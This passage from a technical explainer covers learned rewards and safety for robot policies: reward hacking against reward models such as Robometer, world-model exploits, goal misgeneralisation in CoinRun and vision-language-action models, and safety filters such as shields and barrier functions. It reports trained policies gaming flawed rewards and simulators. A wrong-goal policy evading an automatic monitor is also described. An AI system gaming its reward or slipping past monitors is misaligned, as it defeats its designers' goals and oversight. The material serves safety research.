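A short calculation explains why wrong-object failures grew even though Robometer didn't prefer them to successes. Suppose that outcome i has a starting share pᵢ and that all rollouts with this outcome get the same score rᵢ. An idealised form of training chooses new shares qᵢ to maximise

Σ qᵢrᵢ − β Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The first sum is the average score. The second, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the new shares have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. At the maximum, shifting a tiny share from one outcome to another can't raise the total, so rᵢ − β ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) must be the same for every outcome. Solving for qᵢ gives

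qᵢ = pᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the new shares add up to 1. Optimisation multiplies each starting share by exp(score/β) and rescales.

The next table applies this to the starting shares in the drawer task, with β = 0.4 and invented scores that make successes and wrong-object failures equal.

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(score/0.4) | Share × exp | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
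| Success | 17.2% | 0.6 | 4.48 | 0.77 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.6 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.2 | 1.65 | 1.13 | 45% |

The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow by a factor of almost 1.8, while other failures become less common. Optimising harder doesn't change the ratio between the two. As β approaches zero, the other failures disappear, and the shares approach 55% successes and 45% wrong-object failures.

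When β is large, the shares move only slightly, and an outcome becomes more common if and only if its average score is above the average of all rollouts, which is 0.33 in this example. Robometer's real averages were similar, at 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall.

If wrong-object failures get the highest scores, strong optimisation can also reduce success. This happened in a more restricted experiment, where the policy's weights stayed frozen and training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that steered its movements. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 and successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer would notice the drop in successes, whereas the milder case looks like progress.

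The formula is only approximate for a policy whose weights change, because it reweights existing behaviour and can't predict new behaviour. When Luo and colleagues set β to match the rise in score from training, the formula predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points. The measured increase, averaged over these five Robometer runs and three repeats, was 10.2 points.

### Predicting failures in the stacking task

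The formula needs only the starting policy's rollouts, so it can make predictions before training. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, in which the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores of decoy stacks and target stacks. Comparing decoy stacks with all rollouts would be misleading, because both kinds of stack score well above rollouts in which the robot stacks nothing.

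Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there. With a near-red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training on these scores would make decoy stacks more common. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% over three training runs, but disappeared in control runs that used a true success signal.

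With the two cubes swapped, the same preference favoured the target, so the prediction was no increase in decoy stacks. In the third arrangement, the target was back in the first position, but the decoy was blue in half of the rollouts. Stacks with the blue decoy scored below 0.2, so the average score favoured the target's position and the prediction was again no increase. In both arrangements, decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 88% and 84% respectively.

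A developer can use the same comparison as a check before training. It requires a few hundred rollouts of the starting policy, an outcome label for each and the reward model's scores. Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies and it gave the right answer in all of them. In seven, they made the prediction before training. The check depends on someone having thought of the failure. If nobody had labelled wrong-object failures separately, they would have been averaged together with all the other failures, as they were in the AUROC.

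### Re-rendering the frames

Rewording the instruction doesn't fix the reward. Luo and colleagues subtracted the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction, but the difference was higher for failures involving the wrong object than for successes.

Their successful repair changes the images. After each simulated rollout, they return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leave the robot and the named object unchanged, then render and score the eight frames again. If the robot pulled the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames show the arm moving while that drawer stays still. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes stayed at about 0.6.

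Training on the new scores raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, almost the same as with the control reward. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, they dropped to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the retrained policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, and it failed badly. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so nearly all of them earned no reward. After training with this rule, only 25 of 512 attempts succeeded.

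Re-rendering needs a simulator that can restore each moment of a rollout. On a real robot, nobody can put the drawer back and film the same movements again, and producing the frames with a learned simulator would add that simulator's own errors. The method would also go wrong in tasks where the robot has to move something that the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box in front of the drawer. A simulator that stores every object's position can often measure success directly, as the control reward did here, so re-rendering is most useful where success is hard to express as a formula.

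As another repair, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled rollouts and used its estimate of success as the reward. Training the second policy further with this reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The labels came from the simulator, but for a real robot people could label a few hundred rollouts by hand.

### Low error does not guarantee a good policy

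Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for learned reward models in general, low training error doesn't guarantee a policy with low *regret*, the gap between the policy's true return and the best achievable return.

The reward model's error is averaged over a fixed set of data, but the policy can change which situations occur. Suppose that in one rollout in 1,000, a robot hand blocks the camera's view of the object without grasping it, and the reward model scores this 1 instead of 0. The other 999 rollouts are also failures, and the model correctly scores them 0, so its average error is only 0.001. But a policy that always blocks the view gets a perfect score and never grasps anything.

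A penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't necessarily prevent this. With β = 0.1, the reweighting formula multiplies the share of blocked views by exp(10), or about 22,000. After rescaling, their share rises from 0.1% to 96%.

In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues trained policies with reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on unseen rollouts and the resulting policy's performance. A more accurate model usually has fewer errors for a policy to exploit, but a policy can still exploit a single remaining error if it is able to reach it.

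### Gains on real robots

Learned rewards have brought large improvements on real robots. Lee and colleagues used rewards from RoboReward-8B to improve a policy that had already learned some skill from demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. The same training reached 75% and 90% with rewards from a person, and 10% and 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics.

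Liang and colleagues reported that training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. They found that RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, the same type of error that Luo's team later found in Robometer. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instead used progress scores to give better moments in demonstrations more weight during imitation learning, which improved on ordinary imitation in all four of their real-robot tasks.

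The success rates for RoboReward and Robometer come from 20 trials each. They show that the policies improved, but not how the remaining attempts failed, so wrong-object failures could have increased.

These robots also started from policies that sometimes succeeded, so the reward model mainly had to pick out the better attempts. Learning from scratch is much harder. In *RoboStep*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained policies this way on 75 simulated tasks. The average success rate was 4.4% with Robometer and 8.1% with RoboReward, no better than the 8.8% from a plain task-completion signal. In some of these failures, the policy exploits the reward model. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a simulated nut-assembly task. Its predicted reward rose throughout training because the reward model produced so many false positives, but the policy never completed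 the task.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model, SOLE-R1, to reason in writing about each change in the video before it gives a score. Policies that started with random movements and learned from these scores reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with seven when GPT-5 was the reward model. GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly because policies found ways to raise the score without doing the task. When SOLE-R1 failed, it was more often because its scores were too flat or noisy to learn from. Its advantage may depend on the choice of tasks and training set-up, since it averaged only 11.8% in the RoboStep comparison.

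RoboStep itself averaged 49.0% by using the vision model only to decide whether the current step of a task is complete. A language model splits the task into steps and writes a reward formula for each, using the simulator's data. The comparison favours RoboStep, because its formulas use object positions that the other reward models don't receive. The design also let Zhang and colleagues measure which mistakes reduce success most. With a perfect judge of completed steps, policies succeeded 94.0% of the time on a set of test tasks. Success fell to 66.0% when the judge wrongly rejected 30% of completed steps, and to 21.8% when it wrongly accepted 30% of incomplete ones. After a wrong rejection, the robot stays on the same step and the judge can correct itself later, but a wrong acceptance gives a bonus for unfinished work and switches the reward to the next step.

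## Differences between training and deployment

Even with a faultless reward, a policy has learned only from the situations that came up in training. In deployment it encounters others, and researchers call this mismatch *distribution shift*. It can result from faulty sensors, incorrect physics in the simulator, or the policy's own mistakes, which can take the machine into unfamiliar states. Sometimes a new situation reveals that the policy learned a different goal from the one its designer rewarded.

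### Errors that compound

Suppose a policy learns to stop the cart by imitating a driver. The driver always starts braking 1.1 m from the wall, at a steady 2 m/s², so the cart stops 0.1 m short. The policy copies this almost perfectly, but on one run it reacts two steps late and starts braking at 0.9 m. The cart still brakes at 2 m/s², so it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. Braking at 2.5 m/s² would have stopped it in time, and the brakes can manage 4 m/s², but the driver never braked late, so the recordings contain no harder stop for the policy to imitate.

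The delay was small, but it took the cart into a state missing from the demonstrations, where the policy's next action was more likely to be wrong.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much such errors can cost. Suppose a run has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the expert's own cost is 0. In the states that the expert visits, the policy picks a wrong action with probability e. The first mistake then happens at step t with a probability of at most e. In the worst case the policy never returns to familiar states, so every step from t onwards costs 1. Adding this up over all possible times for the first mistake gives

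expected cost ≤ e(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2

which is of order eT². With e = 0.001, a run of 100 steps can cost up to about 5, and a run of 200 steps up to about 20. If a mistake affected only its own step, the costs would be just 0.1 and 0.2.

A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, which trains the policy on states from its own runs. The policy drives, and the expert then labels each state the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken. The developers add these examples to the training data, retrain and repeat. For the cart, the driver would label the late start with a command of 2.5 m/s².

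After this training, e measures the rate of mistakes in the states that the policy itself visits, so an average run contains about eT mistakes. If the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most u, the total extra cost is at most ueT. This bound grows in proportion to T, not T², as long as mistakes can be undone. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the bound again grows in proportion to T².

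DAgger is awkward on a real robot because a person has to supply exact commands for movements that the policy is controlling, and the half-trained policy makes its mistakes on real hardware. Reinforcement learning gets the same benefit without an expert, because it learns from the policy's own rollouts, including those that go wrong. But it needs so many rollouts that they usually come from a simulator.

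A fixed utility pipeline doesn't depend on examples in this way. Model predictive control (MPC) replans from whatever state the cart is in, so it would calculate the harder braking itself, provided its model of the brakes is right.

### Randomising the simulator

A policy trained in simulation can come to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. *Domain randomisation* counters this by changing the simulator's settings from run to run, in the hope that the real world falls somewhere within the range. Training then maximises

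E[J(π, ξ)]

where ξ is one set of settings, such as brake strength, floor friction and camera position, J(π, ξ) is the policy's expected return under those settings, and the average runs over the settings that the designer chose to sample. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, credit randomisation and related methods with notable successes in walking and in handling rigid objects.

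The designer has to choose the range for each setting. If the cart trained only with brakes that slow it at 3 to 4 m/s², training did not prepare it for brakes that manage 2 m/s² and need a full metre to stop it. As with randomly varied delays, a wider range tends to make the policy more cautious, unless it can infer the settings from the first moments of a run.

Randomisation also can't vary what the simulator doesn't represent. Suppose the simulator gives the whole floor the same friction within each run. No run will have a dry floor with a wet patch just in front of the wall, however many friction values the designer samples. A policy that learned to estimate its braking ability early in a run would overestimate it on such a patch.

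Training may give little weight even to settings within the simulated range, because it maximises average reward. Suppose that in one simulated run in 1,000, the brakes can slow the cart at only 2 m/s². The fast policy crashes in that run, but under the original reward, the time it saves in the other runs outweighs the crash. Training therefore favours it over a gentler policy that never crashes.

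### The box that jumped into the hand

Some tasks are hard to simulate because engineers have to model every object by hand, and conventional simulators handle cloth and other soft materials poorly. A *world model* is a learned simulator that predicts the next observations from past observations and actions. It usually learns from recordings of a real robot, and engineers can then train a policy inside it.

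Sharma and colleagues trained one robot-arm policy by reinforcement learning in a world model and another in a conventional simulator, then tested both on a real arm. The policy from the world model did better at opening a drawer (58% against 34%) and at putting a toy eggplant into a sink (72% against 32%) or a basket (78% against 40%), even though the conventional simulator contained replicas of the test scenes. The policy from the world model did worse at closing a drawer (62% against 74%). The two policies also trained with different rewards, so the simulators may not account for the whole gap.

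A world model is reliable only in situations similar to its training data. Suppose the cart's world model was trained on recordings in which the cart never touched the wall. It might predict that a cart reaching the wall at full speed comes to rest there. In that model, never braking takes 20 steps and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 points, more than the 0.76 points for the fast policy that brakes, so a policy trained in it would learn to drive the cart into the wall.

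*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht et al., 2026) reports that policies trained inside a learned world model exploited its errors. The task was for a Unitree G1 humanoid to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it off a table. The world model learned from 16.5 hours of recordings in which the robot moved and handled objects without a set task. In one rollout, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grip. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it.

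The researchers ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what the same movements did, and trained the world model further on the recordings. They repeated this seven times, which added 4.4 hours of data. People also explored the world model through a virtual-reality headset to find regions it predicted badly. The two tricks no longer worked in the corrected model.

The final policy, trained entirely inside the world model, lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy trained by imitation succeeded in 7 of 10, a difference too small to prove an advantage. A policy trained in the same world model with the standard PPO algorithm succeeded only once. The real-robot tests didn't include a policy from the uncorrected model, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

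Correcting a world model this way requires people to run a policy on real hardware when they already suspect it is wrong. That is acceptable when an arm reaches for a light box, but would be much riskier with a vehicle.

### Why almost every world model is exploitable

A theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) implies that corrections like these can almost never remove every opening. Its definition compares two policies, π and π′. A world model is exploitable if such a pair exists with

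J_real(π) > J_real(π′)  and  J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

so a designer who relies on the model would choose the worse policy.

The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and the same reward in the model as in reality. It also assumes that the available policies include all sufficiently small variations of at least one policy. Under these conditions, every world model is exploitable unless the ranking of all the available policies is the same in the model as in reality, or every policy gets the same return in the model or in reality.

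The proof uses a geometric argument about small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If the model's predicted return and the real return don't rise fastest in the same direction, some small change raises the predicted return and lowers the real one. If the two directions agree everywhere, the model must rank all the policies correctly.

The result holds even among policies that are already close to optimal. It doesn't imply that training will find an exploit or that the loss will be large, and the proof doesn't cover continuous positions and speeds. The result resembles the theorem on unhackable rewards by Skalse and colleagues, but the two differ when a designer restricts the choice to a finite list of policies. In that case, an imperfect but unhackable reward exists under mild conditions, but the same conditions don't guarantee an imperfect world model that is safe from exploitation.

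The paper also gives a condition under which any exploit must be small. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of what happens next, over all states and actions. Let ε be the largest disagreement that the designer will tolerate. If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that the return looks ahead, is no longer than

H = ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

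then the model and reality never rank two policies in opposite orders with both gaps larger than ε.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps, or about a second for a policy that acts ten times a second. Extending H to 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001, so a model must be 100 times as accurate to look about ten times further ahead. Nobody can measure δ for a model that predicts camera images, because it depends on the worst error in any state. But the formula supports the common practice of keeping rollouts in a world model short. It also suggests why a learned model may be safer inside MPC, which plans over a short window and then takes a new sensor reading.

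### Keeping world-model errors in check

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to improve *vision-language-action models*, large robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The world model predicts a few frames at a time and uses its own predictions as input for the next ones, so small errors build up over a rollout, much as they do in imitation learning.

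Jiang and colleagues shorten some rollouts by starting them from recorded images taken just before the point where the policy usually fails. They also update the world model partway through training, using recordings of the improved policy. In simulated tests, where they could measure actual success, the policy's success rate inside the world model kept rising before this update while its actual success rate lagged behind.

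The source of the recordings used to train a world model matters. In one comparison, a world model trained on 1,500 runs of the original policy led to an average success rate of 75.8% on two sets of simulated tasks. Adding 1,000 more runs of that policy raised the rate only to 77.5%, but adding 1,000 runs of the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. DAgger also relies on the principle that accuracy matters most in the states the current policy visits.

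*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2026) extended the method to longer tasks, such as packing a phone into a box, which takes four stages and about 700 steps. When rollouts in the world model started from the beginning of the task, objects drifted or vanished, and the model increasingly overestimated success in the later stages. Starting rollouts equally often from recorded images of each stage raised the real robot's success rate from 30% to 75%. When the researchers instead chose starting stages in proportion to how often the policy reached them, success fell to 20%, mostly because of failures in the last stage.

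*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the world model itself. A second network learns to distinguish the world model's predictions from recordings of the same actions, and the world model trains to reduce the differences. The second network compares several consecutive stretches of video together, because an error in a grasp may become visible only when the arm lifts.

The table gives the gains in real-robot success over the starting policy, in percentage points. For the simpler method, Jiang and colleagues used an earlier technique called WMPO, Liu and colleagues used the uncorrected world model, and Zhou and colleagues used full-length rollouts with a reward for each stage.

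| Real-robot test | Simpler method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, three tasks on a Franka arm | +13.4 | +28.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues, three tasks on a Piper arm | +3.4 | +13.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, four tasks on a two-armed robot | +8.0 | +20.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues, packing a phone | +25 | +45 |

Training in a world model helped in every case, and controlling the model's errors helped further. The phone-packing result is the least certain, because 20 trials per method are too few to distinguish 55% from 75% reliably. The Piper arm, whose control is less precise, improved greatly but still failed in 71% of its attempts after training. Sharma and colleagues warn that policies may exploit a world model's false physics, and they call for rigorous safety checks before anyone uses such policies where safety matters.

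### Losing a skill or keeping it for the wrong goal

Suppose a cart with a camera learns to stop at a charging dock, and in every training run the dock is against the far wall. Driving to the dock and driving to the far wall then earn the same reward. After training, someone moves the dock to the middle of the room. If the cart swerves and gets stuck, its policy has lost its skill. If it steers smoothly past the dock and stops at the wall, it has kept the skill but is using it for the wrong goal. Researchers call this second failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

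The policy scores badly once the dock has moved, even if the reward is correct. This failure differs from reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly on a flawed reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, but the researchers placed it at random in the tests. The policy still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

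A program generated the layouts of the training levels, so they already varied a great deal. That variety taught the policy to handle new obstacles but gave it no information about whether the coin or the end of the level mattered. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the policy go for it much more often, and a larger share helped more. A small share may not be enough in other tasks. In a maze game, a mouse had to find cheese that was always near the upper right corner. The policy kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

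In CoinRun, the critic's estimates of return were a misleading guide to the goal the policy had learned. The critic gave high values to positions beside the final wall, whether or not a coin was there, which suggested that the goal was to reach the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through that wall, the policy kept moving right in all 114 tests, as if its goal were simply to move right.

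### Wrong goals in robot policies

Failures similar to those in CoinRun, a simple game, also occur in current robot policies. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model that had learned a set of simulated tasks by imitation. They changed an instruction or a scene so that the robot had to act differently, then labelled what it did. In 69% of 381 rollouts, the robot followed a familiar behaviour from training, such as placing a bowl on a cabinet when the instruction named a plate. In 27%, it did what the change required or came close. It failed to move coherently in only 4%.

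In nine rollouts, the researchers swapped two objects and shifted them slightly. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but reached for whichever object now stood in the usual place. This shows that the policy used the camera images to guide its movement rather than replaying recorded movements, but chose the object out of a habit from training.

These policies learned by imitation, without a reward, so the instruction serves as the goal. The cause of failure is much the same as in CoinRun. In the demonstrations, each instruction went with one narrow set of movements, so a policy could succeed without checking where the named object was. More demonstrations of the same kind didn't fix the problem.

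Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in visibly different scenes, and trained on them in matched pairs. On a real UR5e arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40, with 400 demonstrations in each case. The scenes have to look different enough for this to work. When the researchers mirrored each scene from front to back in one simulated version, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks dropped from 94% to 24%.

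Robot policies can also fail in the opposite way, by forming a coherent intention but carrying out the movements badly. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) reports that vision-language-action models often did this in unfamiliar situations, in tests on 50 simulated tasks. Such tests are no longer rare, and *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) cites several more. But results from imitation don't show how often reinforcement learning produces wrong goals on real robots. The real arm that pulled the wrong drawer after training with Robometer had learned from a faulty reward, so it isn't a clear example of goal misgeneralisation.

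### Why a wrong goal is harder to notice

If the dock is against the wall in every training run, a policy that seeks the dock and one that seeks the wall behave identically, so even ten thousand successful runs can't show which one was learned. To tell them apart, someone has to think of testing the policy with the dock away from the wall.

When a policy loses skill after a change, the failure is often visible in its movement. A cart stalls or jerks, or a gripper drops what it holds. A policy with the wrong goal may move as smoothly as when it succeeds, so a bystander who doesn't know the instruction has no reason to intervene. An automatic monitor that looks for unusual movements may miss the failure for the same reason.

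A success rate doesn't distinguish failures in which the policy follows a familiar behaviour from other failures. To tell them apart, Chen and colleagues had to compare each rollout with the original task, the requested task and the other tasks in training. A second person independently labelled 117 rollouts, and the two sets of labels agreed well but not perfectly on which rollouts followed a familiar behaviour.

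Langosco and colleagues argue that a policy without the necessary skill causes only accidents, whereas a capable policy with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

A fixed utility pipeline has a written objective, such as the distance to the dock, which doesn't change when the dock moves. A learned policy has no written objective, although its internal values may hold some of the same information. Chen and colleagues examined 45 rollouts in which π₀.₅ carried out a familiar task other than the original one. They compared its internal values with those produced by each of ten known instructions in the same scene. In 34 cases, the closest match was the task the robot carried out, compared with 22 when they compared only the wording of the instructions. The method needs a list of candidate tasks, so it can't identify a goal that isn't on the list.

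## Safety filters that override unsafe actions

A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state. It can limit the damage from a wrong goal without any knowledge of the policy's goal or training, but it enforces only the limits that someone wrote into it. For example, the filter would not intervene if a cart went past its charging dock and stopped safely at the wall, because the cart would have broken no limit.

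### Policy, checker and fallback

The learned policy proposes an action, a *checker* tests whether it is safe, and a simpler *fallback controller* takes over if it isn't. For the cart, the fallback is full braking.

The checker has to test more than whether the next state is safe. A cart moving at 2 m/s, 0.55 m from the wall, can coast for another 0.05 seconds without hitting it, but it would then be 0.45 m away and need 0.5 m to stop. The checker therefore allows a proposed action only if the fallback could still keep the machine safe afterwards. Otherwise, the fallback takes over at once, and it can still succeed because the previous check confirmed that it could.

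The same reasoning proved the cart's pipeline safe, with the reserve plan in place of the fallback. It holds for any policy, however badly trained, as long as the filter's model and sensor readings are accurate. The main types of filter differ in how they determine which states the fallback can handle.

### Shields computed from a finite model

If a machine has a limited number of states and actions, a computer can examine all of them. The computer marks every harmful state, then every state in which every available action might lead to a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The resulting *shield* permits only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe two guarantees of such a shield: a machine that starts in a safe state never reaches a harmful one, and the shield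 never interferes with a policy that was already safe.

Computing a shield requires a complete table of what each action can do in each state. If an engineer divides every quantity into 100 values, a cart described by its distance and speed has 10,000 states. A robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, has 10²⁸, which is too many to list. Once the shield has been computed, checking an action only takes a look-up.

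A classical shield blocks any action that has any chance of leading to harm. If a cart's brakes fail once in ten million stops, the shield keeps the cart parked. Heck and colleagues proved that a shield that permits a small risk cannot always guarantee both that the risk stays within the limit and that it blocks no more actions than necessary.

Suppose a warehouse sends a cart into one of two aisles at random, with equal probability. In either aisle, driving fast always causes a crash and driving slowly never does. The permitted crash probability is 50%, so a policy that drives fast in only one aisle, left or right, meets the limit. But the shield observes a single run, so when a cart speeds up in the left aisle, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done in the right one. If the shield permits speeding in both aisles, a policy that always drives fast will always crash. If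 it forbids speeding in one or both aisles, it interferes with at least one policy that meets the limit.

Some practical shields permit any action that is only slightly riskier than the safest one, but these small risks can together exceed the limit on total risk. Heck and colleagues built shields that stay within this limit and become more permissive as they process more recorded histories. However, a permissive shield may need a very large number of histories.

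Engineers usually have to estimate the model's probabilities from data, which is another source of error. If none of 100 trials of an action ended in a collision, the simplest estimate of the risk is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends up to 3.6%. Lowering that limit to about 0.04% takes 10,000 trials without a collision. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes shields that assume the worst probabilities within such intervals. In small test environments, including versions of Pacman, these shields met the required safety level, while shields based on simple estimates often violated it when data were scarce. The cautious shields earned less reward at first, and in one environment the smallest samples left too much uncertainty to build one.

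### Barrier functions

For a machine with continuous positions and speeds, an engineer can sometimes replace the table with a formula. A *control barrier function* h measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. For the cart, with maximum braking a, a suitable choice is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2a)

The filter then requires that h fall no faster than a fixed proportion α of its present value:

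dh/dt ≥ −αh

As h approaches zero, so does the permitted rate of decrease, so h can't become negative.

If the cart brakes at b, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate b. This gives dh/dt = −v(1 − b/a), and the rule becomes

b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

At d = 1 m and v = 2 m/s, with a = 4 m/s² and α = 1 per second, h is 0.5 m and the cart must brake at 3 m/s² or more. The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule, so it raises proposed braking of 1 m/s² to 3 m/s² but leaves 3.5 m/s² unchanged. A larger α delays the intervention. With α = 4 per second, the cart could still coast at this point.

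Now suppose the range finder overstates distance by 0.5 m, so it reads 1 m when the wall is 0.5 m away. The true h is zero, and only full braking at 4 m/s² can stop the cart in time. But the filter calculates h = 0.5 m as before and accepts braking at 3 m/s². If the policy never brakes harder than the filter requires, the cart satisfies the filter's rule all the way but still hits the wall at just over 1 m/s.

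If engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.5 m, they can subtract 0.5 m from h to restore the guarantee. But when the sensor is accurate, the cart stops at least 0.5 m from the wall, so it cannot complete its original task of stopping within 0.2 m.

A barrier function takes little computation to evaluate, but someone has to find a valid one. Suppose an engineer chose the plain distance, h = d, with α = 4 per second. The rule would then permit 2 m/s at 0.5 m from the wall. To keep satisfying it, the cart would have to slow down at 8 m/s², twice what its brakes can deliver. The formula with v²/(2a) works because it includes the stopping distance.

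*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) describes a filter for a four-legged robot moving among many obstacles. The filter simulates the robot coming to a stop from its present motion and checks its predicted positions at 20 future moments against 120 laser range readings. It then combines the resulting 2,400 conditions into a single barrier function. This takes 2.5 ms on a powerful graphics card, compared with 30.5 ms for an optimiser that handles every condition separately.

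The filter was also active during training. On simulated maps like those used in training, the robot reached its goal in 99.7% of runs with the filter and 95.1% after Cinun and Hu switched it off. The policy had therefore learned to avoid most collisions by itself, and the filter prevented nearly all the remaining failures. The next table gives success rates on unfamiliar maps. The second column shows a policy trained and tested without a filter, and the third shows a barrier function that checks only the robot's current clearance.

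| Change from the training maps | No filter | Present clearance only | SAFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| More obstacles, start and goal reversed | 34.2% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| Narrower passages | 20.8% | 48.4% | 88.6% |
| New obstacle shapes, tighter gaps | 17.4% | 33.8% | 61.4% |

Testing the stopping manoeuvre clearly helps, but 38.6% of runs on the most difficult maps still ended in a collision or a fall. A theorem shows that the filter keeps the robot safe, but it applies only to a simplified model that moves exactly as commanded and receives continuous corrections. The runs used a simulated legged robot whose filter updated only ten times a second. A real robot succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts on one course and 23 of 30 on another.

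Rewarding a policy during training for needing few corrections from the filter can lower its success rate. When Cinun and Hu removed this reward, success on the most difficult maps rose from 61.4% to 76.2%.

### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* calculates which states a machine can get into, or can still avoid. In the Hamilton–Jacobi version, an engineer defines a margin ℓ(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and solves

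V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

where f(s, a) is the state that follows from action a. V(s) is the smallest margin that will occur from state s onwards if the machine does everything it can to stay safe. If V is negative, no action can prevent the failure. For the cart, the best action is full braking, and the closest it then comes to the wall is d − v²/(2a). The calculation therefore produces the barrier function h, without anyone having to guess it.

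An exact solution identifies the largest possible set of safe states, so the filter never intervenes earlier than it has to. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) explains that neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but without the formal guarantee.

A filter can save computation by checking only whether one particular stopping manoeuvre is safe. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to a robot arm working beside people. A thousand times a second, the filter calculates all the space the arm could occupy while stopping and all the space the person could reach in that time. For example, if a hand can move at 2 m/s and the arm needs 0.1 s to stop, every point within 0.2 m of the hand counts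 as occupied. If the two regions overlap, the arm starts the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check. For tasks that involve touching a person, the filter instead limits the energy of a possible impact.

Each safety check by the filter takes 0.20 ms on average. The guarantee assumes known limits on measurement error, sensor delay and how fast a person can move. In tests of sorting blocks, taking blocks from a hand and feeding, policies broke the safety limits in every run without the filter and in none with it. The average success rate was 80% with the filter and 79% without it. These feeding trials used a printed face with a cut-out mouth.

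### Predictive filters

A *predictive filter* uses the machinery of model predictive control (MPC) but not its task objective. At every step it solves

minimise over u₀, …, uₙ₋₁:  ‖u₀ − u_policy‖²

under the same constraints as MPC. The filter therefore looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal that still leaves a safe plan. If the solver finds none, the machine carries out the rest of the previous plan.

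If the policy proposes coasting when the cart is at 0.55 m and moving at 2 m/s, the predictive filter would brake at about 2 m/s² for one step and then brake fully. The barrier function with α = 1 per second would require 3.9 m/s² at the same point and would have started braking much earlier. A predictive filter therefore restricts the policy less but intervenes later and more abruptly.

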